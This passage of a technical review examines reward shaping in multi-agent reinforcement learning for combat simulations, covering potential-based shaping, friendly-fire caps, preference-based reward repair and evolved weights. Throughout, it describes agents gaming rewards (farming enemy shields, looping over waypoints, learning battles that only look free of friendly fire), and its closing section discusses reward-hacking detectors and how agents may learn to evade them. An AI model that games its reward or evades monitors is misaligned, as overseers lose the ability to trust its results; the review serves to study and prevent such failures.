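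For large unmanned battles, *Tactical reward shaping for large-scale combat by multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Duo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports both a proof that its shaping preserves Nash equilibria and improvements in learning efficiency and attack accuracy. The improvements are not evidence that the equilibria are preserved, because a reward that changes the objective can also speed up learning. Checking the guarantee requires confirming that both the formula and the code include the discount factor γ and set the potential to zero at the end of each episode.

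### Fading the shaping out

Designers who can't find a suitable potential can multiply the intermediate rewards by a weight w that falls from 1 to 0 during training, so that only the original reward remains at the end.

Return to the last StarCraft enemy, with 100 points of health and a shield that regrows by 50. Killing it earns 100w for damage and 210 for the kill and the victory, while each cycle of farming earns 50w. A team with time for ten cycles does better by farming as long as

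500w > 100w + 210,

which means until w falls below about 0.53. Below that, killing the enemy earns more. The agents then have to unlearn farming, so the designers need to leave enough training time after the weight has fallen.

If the shaping reward is potential-based, the best policy is the same at every weight, provided the weight changes only between episodes. A change during an episode can reopen the loophole. For example, if the weight w falls from 1 to 0.5 after the agents strip a shield, they earn 50 for the damage and lose only 25 when the shield grows back.

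Devlin and Kudenko (2012) point out in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the earlier proofs assume the potential of a state never changes. A designer can restore the cancellation by including the weight in the potential, so that each state's potential is calculated with the weight in force when the battle reaches that state. With γ = 1, the potential of the full-strength enemy then rises from −150 to −75 as the weight halves, and the agents receive 75 whether they farm or wait.

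How quickly the shaping reward fades also matters. In the Pommerman experiment by Huynh and colleagues, fading it in step with the agents' success worked better than fading it on a fixed schedule. If shaping fades before the agents can win, they are left with the sparse reward that made shaping necessary.

### Learning from two rewards at once

A different approach is to train two policies, an auxiliary one that learns from the shaped reward and a main one that learns only from the sparse reward. *Action Guidance* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) tested this in µRTS, a simplified strategy game in which players gather resources, build units and fight. At first, the auxiliary policy chooses most of the actions.

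In one version, the auxiliary policy chooses 95% of the actions for the first 800,000 steps, and its share then falls steadily to zero over the next million. Both policies learn from the same games, so the main policy can learn from victories it could not yet have achieved alone.

Learning from another policy's actions requires a correction. The algorithm multiplies each update by a ratio, which is the main policy's probability of choosing the action divided by the probability under the policy that chose it. If the auxiliary policy attacks with probability 0.8 and the main policy with probability 0.2, the ratio for an attack chosen by the auxiliary policy is 0.25. Large or small ratios make training unstable, so Huang and Ontañón limit their influence.

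In the hardest of three tasks, the agent had to defeat an opponent that acted mostly at random. The sparse reward was 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The shaped reward gave 5 for a win, 7 for each combat unit produced, 1 for each attack and at most 1 for each other useful step. An agent could therefore earn more by producing one combat unit than by winning.

The agents trained on this shaped reward learned to build units and attack, but not to finish the game quickly. In the example that Huang and Ontañón present as typical, one such agent still had not won after 6,000 game steps, while the agent trained with action guidance was about to win after 440. Across all three tasks, action guidance needed almost as little training experience as reward shaping.

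The main policy never receives the shaped reward, so that reward does not have to be potential-based. But it must lead the auxiliary policy to some victories, or the main policy has nothing to learn from. Even with guidance, the main policy sometimes failed to learn anything useful in early experiments. Huang and Ontañón suspected that too many updates came from games without any reward, so they made the algorithm skip those updates.

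A nearly random opponent makes such victories fairly easy to find, so the results may not carry over to a competent enemy. Designers using the method in combat simulations would also have to include any friendly-fire or ammunition penalty in the main policy's reward. If only the auxiliary policy were penalized, the main policy might copy its restraint at first, then lose that restraint while learning to win on its own.

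## What can replace hand-set weights, and how are bad weights found?

Potential-based shaping speeds up learning, but the designer still has to choose the size of the friendly-fire penalty. To avoid setting the penalty directly, a designer can cap friendly fire, rank the objectives, or postpone the choice until after training. Other methods learn the reward from people's judgements or from the results of battles. All of these methods still require somebody to decide what counts as a good battle. Researchers have tried few of them in combat simulations.

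### Capping friendly fire

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit and the algorithm finds the penalty. Write W(π) for the share of battles that a policy π wins and C(π) for the average number of allies it kills per battle. With a cap of d, the task is to

maximise W(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d.

A common method trains the agents on the reward

r = (1 for a win) − λ × (allies killed)

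and adjusts the multiplier λ (lambda) after each batch of battles:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (C − d)).

Here C is the friendly-fire rate in the latest batch and η (eta) sets how fast λ changes. The multiplier rises while the agents exceed the cap and falls while they stay below it. With a cap of 0.05 (one ally per 20 battles), η = 4 and λ starting at zero, three updates might look like this:

| Batch | Allies killed per battle | Change in λ | New λ |
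|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 4 × (0.30 − 0.05) = +1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 4 × (0.15 − 0.05) = +0.40 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 4 × (0.04 − 0.05) = −0.04 | 1.36 |

The multiplier replaces the friendly-fire penalty F in the break-even rule for firing. The penalty starts at zero early in training, when a heavy one could stop agents from firing at all, and grows only if they keep killing allies.

A low cap makes the multiplier λ slow to fall after it rises too far, and a cap of zero prevents it from falling at all. With a cap of 0.05, if the agents kill 0.30 allies per battle for ten batches, λ reaches 10. If they then stop firing, λ falls by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 per batch and takes 50 batches to return to zero.

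No published study appears to have trained combat agents under a cap on friendly fire. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) reports that behavioural constraints made reward hacking 28.1% less frequent and lowered performance by 5.7%. Its 15 environments include the arcade shooters Space Invaders and Asteroids but no team combat. The paper does not specify what the constraints were.

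The designer still chooses the cap and what counts towards it. If only kills count, agents can wound allies freely or leave them exposed to enemy fire. A cap on the average also does not limit how many allies die in a single battle. A policy that kills two allies in one battle out of every 40 meets the cap of 0.05 exactly.

### Putting friendly fire before winning

Under strict priority, also called lexicographic ordering, the designer compares policies on friendly fire first and uses wins only to break ties. No fixed penalty exactly reproduces this ordering. Even if the penalty for killing an ally is 1,000 times the reward for a win, a tactic that raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points still increases expected reward if it raises the chance of killing an ally by less than 0.01 percentage points.

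Taken literally, strict priority favours agents that never fire:

| Policy | Allies killed per 1,000 battles | Battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 0 | 0% |
| Careful | 2 | 70% |
| Aggressive | 30 | 80% |

The designer therefore needs a tolerance. If every policy with at most five friendly kills per 1,000 battles counts as equally safe, the careful policy ranks first, as it would under a cap of five.

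If the tolerance is defined as a difference between two policies, there may be no best policy. Suppose that two policies tie on friendly fire whenever they differ by at most five friendly kills, and that wins break the tie. Policies A, B and C kill 0, 4 and 8 allies and win 60%, 70% and 80% of battles. B then beats A on wins and C beats B on wins, but A beats C on friendly fire. Comparing each policy with a fixed limit on friendly kills avoids this cycle.

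An agent can also apply the priority at every step. It learns to estimate each action's risk of killing an ally and chance of winning, discards the actions that are too risky, and picks the remaining action with the best chance of winning. If the estimated risk is 1% for holding fire, 1.5% for moving and 4% for shooting, an agent with a tolerance of one percentage point above the safest action rules out shooting, and it moves if that makes a win more likely than holding fire. Small tolerances can add up, though, and an agent that accepts an extra 1% risk at each of 20 steps has accepted about 18% in total.

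There also appear to be no combat results for this method. A person has to choose the order of the objectives and the tolerance, and the agent can exploit whatever the top objective leaves out. For example, if the top objective is to avoid friendly fire, an agent can meet it by fleeing and letting the enemy kill its team-mate.

### Choosing the weights after training

Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the reward terms separate so that people can choose the weights after training. Källström and Heintz want this for pilot training because instructors may not know in advance which kind of opponent a student will need, and because people who find it hard to state weights may still be able to choose between trained policies.

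Källström and Heintz tested the idea with their strike aircraft and radar-jamming escort, which have to reach a target protected by air defences. The reward at each step was

r = θ × (time reward) + (1 − θ) × (safety reward) + (progress towards the target),

where θ (theta) sets the priority of speed over safety. They drew θ at random between 0.2 and 0.8 before each training episode and included it in what the agents observed. The agents could therefore learn how to act at each setting, and a user could change θ afterwards without retraining them. Over 1,000 simulated missions, the average returns were:

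| θ | Safety return | Time return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (safe) | −358 | −396 |
| 0.5 | −400 | −350 |
| 0.8 (fast) | −485 | −339 |

Both columns change in the intended direction. In one example, the safe pair lined up before coming within range of the air defences and took 179 seconds, while the fast pair flew in before lining up properly and took 141 seconds. The safety return varied a lot between missions, with a standard deviation of about 270 or more. Agents trained with a single-agent algorithm responded much less to θ.

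The method still uses some hand-set weights. Safety means flying in formation and pointing the jammer correctly, and Källström and Heintz chose the scale of each part by hand so that none would dominate. The printed formula also has a possible loophole. A perfectly placed pair earns a safety reward of 0.5 per second and loses 1 per second for time. With θ = 0.2, the net reward is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.2 per second, so the pair would gain by arriving later, as it would for any θ below one third. The agents do not seem to have exploited this much. If the time returns add up both aircraft, the safe missions lasted about 198 seconds on average, well short of the 300-second limit.

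In *Incorporation of Military Doctrines and Objectives into an AI Agent* (2023), Möbius, Kallfass and colleagues from Airbus and the German armed forces trained one policy to command a ground battalion of up to ten companies. An operator sets the priority in words, such as attacking as quickly as possible or keeping losses low. The instruction is part of the agent's observation, and each instruction has its own reward. An agent trained with three priorities learned more slowly at first than one trained with a single priority, but later reached a higher win rate.

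Möbius and colleagues show that the companies move differently under the two instructions, but report no figures for losses or completion times under either, so it is unclear how closely the agent complied. An operator could also read too much into the wording of an instruction, because the agent learns what it means only from the reward attached to it. If the reward for keeping losses low ignores wounded soldiers, the agent will ignore them too.

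In a shooting game, Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, did without a single reward during training. Their Doom agent learned to predict how each action would change its ammunition, health and kills over the next 32 steps. It then multiplied the predictions by a list of weights, called the goal, and took the action with the highest total. With invented predictions, the choice works like this:

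| Action | Ammunition | Health | Kills | Total for goal (0.5, 0.5, 1) | Total for goal (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | −0.4 | −0.6 | +1 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Fetch a medical kit | 0 | +0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The agent attacks under the first goal and fetches the kit under the second, using the same predictions. Dosovitskiy and Koltun found that an agent trained on random goals did nearly as well on the standard goal as one trained only for it, and outperformed that agent on very different goals. Their agent also won a track of the 2016 Visual Doom AI Competition. The agent had no allies in the experiment, so the results don't cover friendly fire. A designer could add allies killed as a fourth quantity, but rare events are hard to predict.

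Choosing weights late lets people see what the weights do before committing to them. But somebody still has to choose which quantities to weight, and an agent can game a badly measured quantity at any weight above zero. Weighted sums can also miss useful compromises. Suppose three policies win 90%, 70% and 60% of battles and kill 10, 5 and 0 allies per 100 battles. The middle policy is not the best at any penalty, because it beats the first only if the penalty per ally killed is more than 4 percentage points of wins, and beats the last only if the penalty is less than 2.

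### Repairing a reward by comparing battles

A designer who has a roughly correct reward can keep it and learn a correction. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* calls its method preference-based reward repair. The new reward is

r_new = r_old + g,

where g is a neural network that starts at zero. The program trains a policy on the current reward, pairs its episodes with episodes from a reference policy, and asks a person which of each pair is better. It then adjusts g to fit the answers and trains the policy again. The model assumes that the person prefers episode A to episode B with probability

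1 / (1 + e^−(G_A − G_B)),

where G_A and G_B are the two returns under the new reward.

When the StarCraft team has one enemy left, ten cycles of farming its shield earn 500, and killing it earns 310. A person prefers the kill, so the reward ranks the pair wrongly. Raising the reward for the kill or lowering the reward for farming could fix this. The repair method favours lowering, because reward hacking usually comes from rewarding something too much. A correction of −20 per cycle would bring farming down to 300, just below the kill. As far as possible, the method leaves the reward unchanged where it already ranks a pair correctly.

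The paper tested the method on traffic, epidemic policy, insulin dosing and a gridworld about watering tomatoes, but not on combat. In all four, the repaired reward led to better policies than the reference policy. Within the number of comparisons tested, the method did at least as well as the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch. It also performed well when the reference policy was random.

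However, the answers came from a program that knew the true reward, not from people. In the insulin task, performance also got worse when agents trained on the repaired reward for longer than they had during the repair, so an agent can still find errors that the comparisons did not cover.

In combat simulations, a person would have to compare whole battles. Someone watching a recording may not notice which aircraft shot down an ally, so the agent could learn to produce battles that only look free of friendly fire. Showing the person a list of kills that names each shooter would make this harder.

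### Learning intermediate rewards from results

ARMS, the method by Abboud and Gal, learns intermediate rewards without human feedback. It stores short stretches of play, ranks pairs of them by the sparse reward they earned, and trains a network to assign the higher-ranked stretch a higher total reward. The agents then train on the network's rewards instead of the original ones, and the two stages alternate. All agents share one reward network, so each adds to its training data.

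Abboud and Gal tested ARMS only on agents that find paths across a grid to one target after another. The original reward is 0.01 for each waypoint reached, and in the main tests the agents received the accumulated reward every 20 steps. With 16 agents and one of the two learning algorithms, the teams' total reward was 2,156 with ARMS, 1,307 with potential-based shaping and 1,213 without shaping.

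Yet the whole team of 16 ARMS agents reached only about 0.002 targets per step, or one every two episodes. The agents had learned to step back and forth over a waypoint and collect the reward each time they returned. With much more random exploration during training, they reached about eight targets per episode.

The original reward was at fault because it gave credit for the same waypoint more than once. ARMS learned that reward accurately and helped the agents exploit it. Similarly, an automatic method in StarCraft could learn that removing shields is valuable.

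Combat would also be difficult because Abboud and Gal compare stretches of 16 steps. If the only reward comes at the end of a battle of several hundred steps, most stretches earn nothing and the program cannot rank them. A designer would need longer stretches and would still have to get the sparse reward right. If that reward counts only wins, killing an ally does not lower a stretch's rank unless the team goes on to lose.

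### Evolved weights and rewards written by language models

DeepMind evolved the reward weights of agents playing Capture the Flag, a team game in which players tag opponents with a laser and carry the enemy's flag back to their own base. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) describe the experiment in *Human-Level Performance in 3D Multiplayer Games with Population-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 30 agents at once, each with its own reward weights for events such as tagging an opponent or picking up the flag. From time to time, an agent that was losing to another copied that agent's network and reward weights, with small random changes. Reward weights that helped agents win therefore spread through the population. The trained agents won more often than strong human players.

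This is the clearest success for automatic weights in a game with shooting, but evolution selected the weights only for winning matches. If killing an ally now and then helps a team win, evolution will shrink a friendly-fire penalty towards zero. To prevent this, the designer has to include friendly fire in the measure that decides which agents get copied, which again means choosing a cap on friendly fire or an exchange rate between it and winning. The method also needs a simulator fast enough to train a whole population of agents.

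Language models can write the reward formula itself. Deng and colleagues mention Eureka, a 2023 system by Ma, Liang and colleagues in which a language model reads the simulator's code and a task description, then writes several reward functions as programs. The system trains an agent on each one and scores the agents with a separate measure of success. It sends the model the results, including how each reward term changed during training, and the model writes improved versions. With GPT-4, Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks.

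None of those tasks was a battle. Deng and colleagues did use language models in StarCraft, but to write scripts for the opponents. One model planned a strategy for each side, others turned the plans into code, and another suggested improvements based on the results.

In a system like Eureka, a person still has to define the measure of success, and the search can exploit it. If that measure is the win rate against one scripted enemy, the system will select rewards that teach agents to beat the script, even if they do it by hiding until the enemies get stuck. People can at least read a reward written as a program and work out its exchange rates by hand, which they cannot do with a neural network such as the one in ARMS.

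### Logging terms and events

The hand checks that Knox and colleagues propose can catch some bad weights before training. After that, designers have to compare what the agents earn with what they do. It helps to log every reward term separately, because the total can hide a change in where it comes from. For the StarCraft battle against five Zealots, before scaling, a log might show:

| Reward term | Normal win | Stripping all five shields five times |
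|---|---|---|
| Damage | 750 | 1,250 |
| Kills | 50 | 0 |
| Victory | 200 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,250 |

The total has risen by a quarter, which looks like progress, but all of it now comes from damage.

The simulator by Sun and Tan can produce this kind of log, but setting a weight to zero also stops the simulator from calculating that term. A designer who switches off the penalty for duplicate launches, for example, can no longer see in the log whether agents make them. Sun and Tan also give no example of using the log to find a bad weight. For their two-against-two training, they publish only the average total reward, from one run per algorithm, so readers cannot tell which terms improved.

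A log of reward terms cannot show that a term is missing, so designers also need to count events whether or not the reward includes them, such as wins, time-outs, shots per kill, allies killed by teammates and allies lost. The MA-Trace agents' return rose while they won fewer battles, a problem revealed by their win rate. The win rate would not reveal that a team wins by shooting through its own members, but a count of allies killed by teammates would.

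Detecting rare events takes many test battles. If agents kill an ally in 1% of battles, there is about a 5% chance of seeing no friendly kill in 300 battles. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a designer needs about 3,000 battles without a friendly kill.

### Testing against unfamiliar opponents

Event counts from training describe only the opponents that the agents trained against. Deng and colleagues' tests with new StarCraft scripts showed how badly some policies do against others. Their battles between three Stalkers and different numbers of Zealots also suggest why. The table shows how often teams trained against the original script beat the new ones:

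| Enemies | QMIX | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Zealots | 34% | 41% |
| 4 Zealots | 75% | 45% |
| 5 Zealots | 53% | 54% |

With both algorithms, teams trained against four or five Zealots did better than teams trained against three, even though their test battles were harder. Deng and colleagues explain that simple aggression is enough to beat three Zealots under the original script, so agents may never learn the kiting they need against larger groups.

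The win rate can drop for reasons other than a bad reward. Deng and colleagues also trained ten marines against eleven whose script attacked either the nearest unit or the weakest one. Both algorithms won nearly every battle against either script alone. When the enemy chose between the two scripts at random, the algorithms won only 37% and 39% of battles after the same amount of training. A weak marine should retreat from an enemy that attacks the nearest unit, but step forward as bait if the enemy attacks the weakest. The agents therefore had to work out which script they faced, and changing the reward weights would not remove that problem.

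A designer can separate these causes by training a second team directly against the new opponent with the same reward. If that team wins, the reward is good enough for this opponent, and the first team had relied on its old opponent. Tests against unfamiliar opponents are most useful for finding weaknesses in the simulator's scripts. They reveal a weak friendly-fire penalty only if the designer also counts friendly kills.

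### Automated detectors and stress tests

Shihab and colleagues built software that looks for reward hacking during training. They revised the study in January 2026 under the title *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*. An evaluator stress test checks whether a high score comes from doing the task well or from a weakness in whatever measures the score.

The 2025 version combines six detectors. One compares the ratio of training reward to true performance with its usual value, and another detects drops in the correlation between the two. Others flag unusual sequences of actions, impossible scores and signs that the agent has tampered with its reward. Shihab and colleagues had three experts label 2,156 episodes, 21.3% of which contained reward hacking according to the experts. On these episodes, 78.4% of the software's alarms were correct (its precision),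 and it caught 81.7% of the hacked episodes (its recall). It raised the alarm an average of about 12 episodes after hacking began and added about 4% to the computing time.

In 1,000 such episodes, the software would catch 174 of the 213 hacked ones and raise 48 false alarms. Where hacking is rarer, a larger share of its alarms would be false. If only 20 of 1,000 episodes were hacked and the error rates stayed the same, it would catch about 16 and raise about 60 false alarms, so only one alarm in five would be correct. A stricter threshold would raise the share of correct alarms to between 85% and 90% on the original mix of episodes, but the software would miss about a third of the hacked ones.

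The detectors would need some adaptation for combat. The correlation detector works on windows of 50 steps, but in a long battle most windows contain neither a win nor a loss to compare the reward with. The detector for unusual actions could also flag a legitimate new tactic. Shihab and colleagues acknowledge that the software needs a well-defined true objective. If a designer never thought of counting friendly fire, it would be missing from both the reward and the true objective, and detectors that compare the two would miss it.

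They also warn that agents may learn to evade the detectors. This is most likely if an alarm lowers the agent's reward, because training then favours any behaviour that avoids alarms. Designers can reduce the risk by keeping the detectors out of the reward and using them only to decide which battles a person should watch. Discarding every training run that sets off an alarm would bring back some of the risk, because policies that hack the reward undetected would survive.
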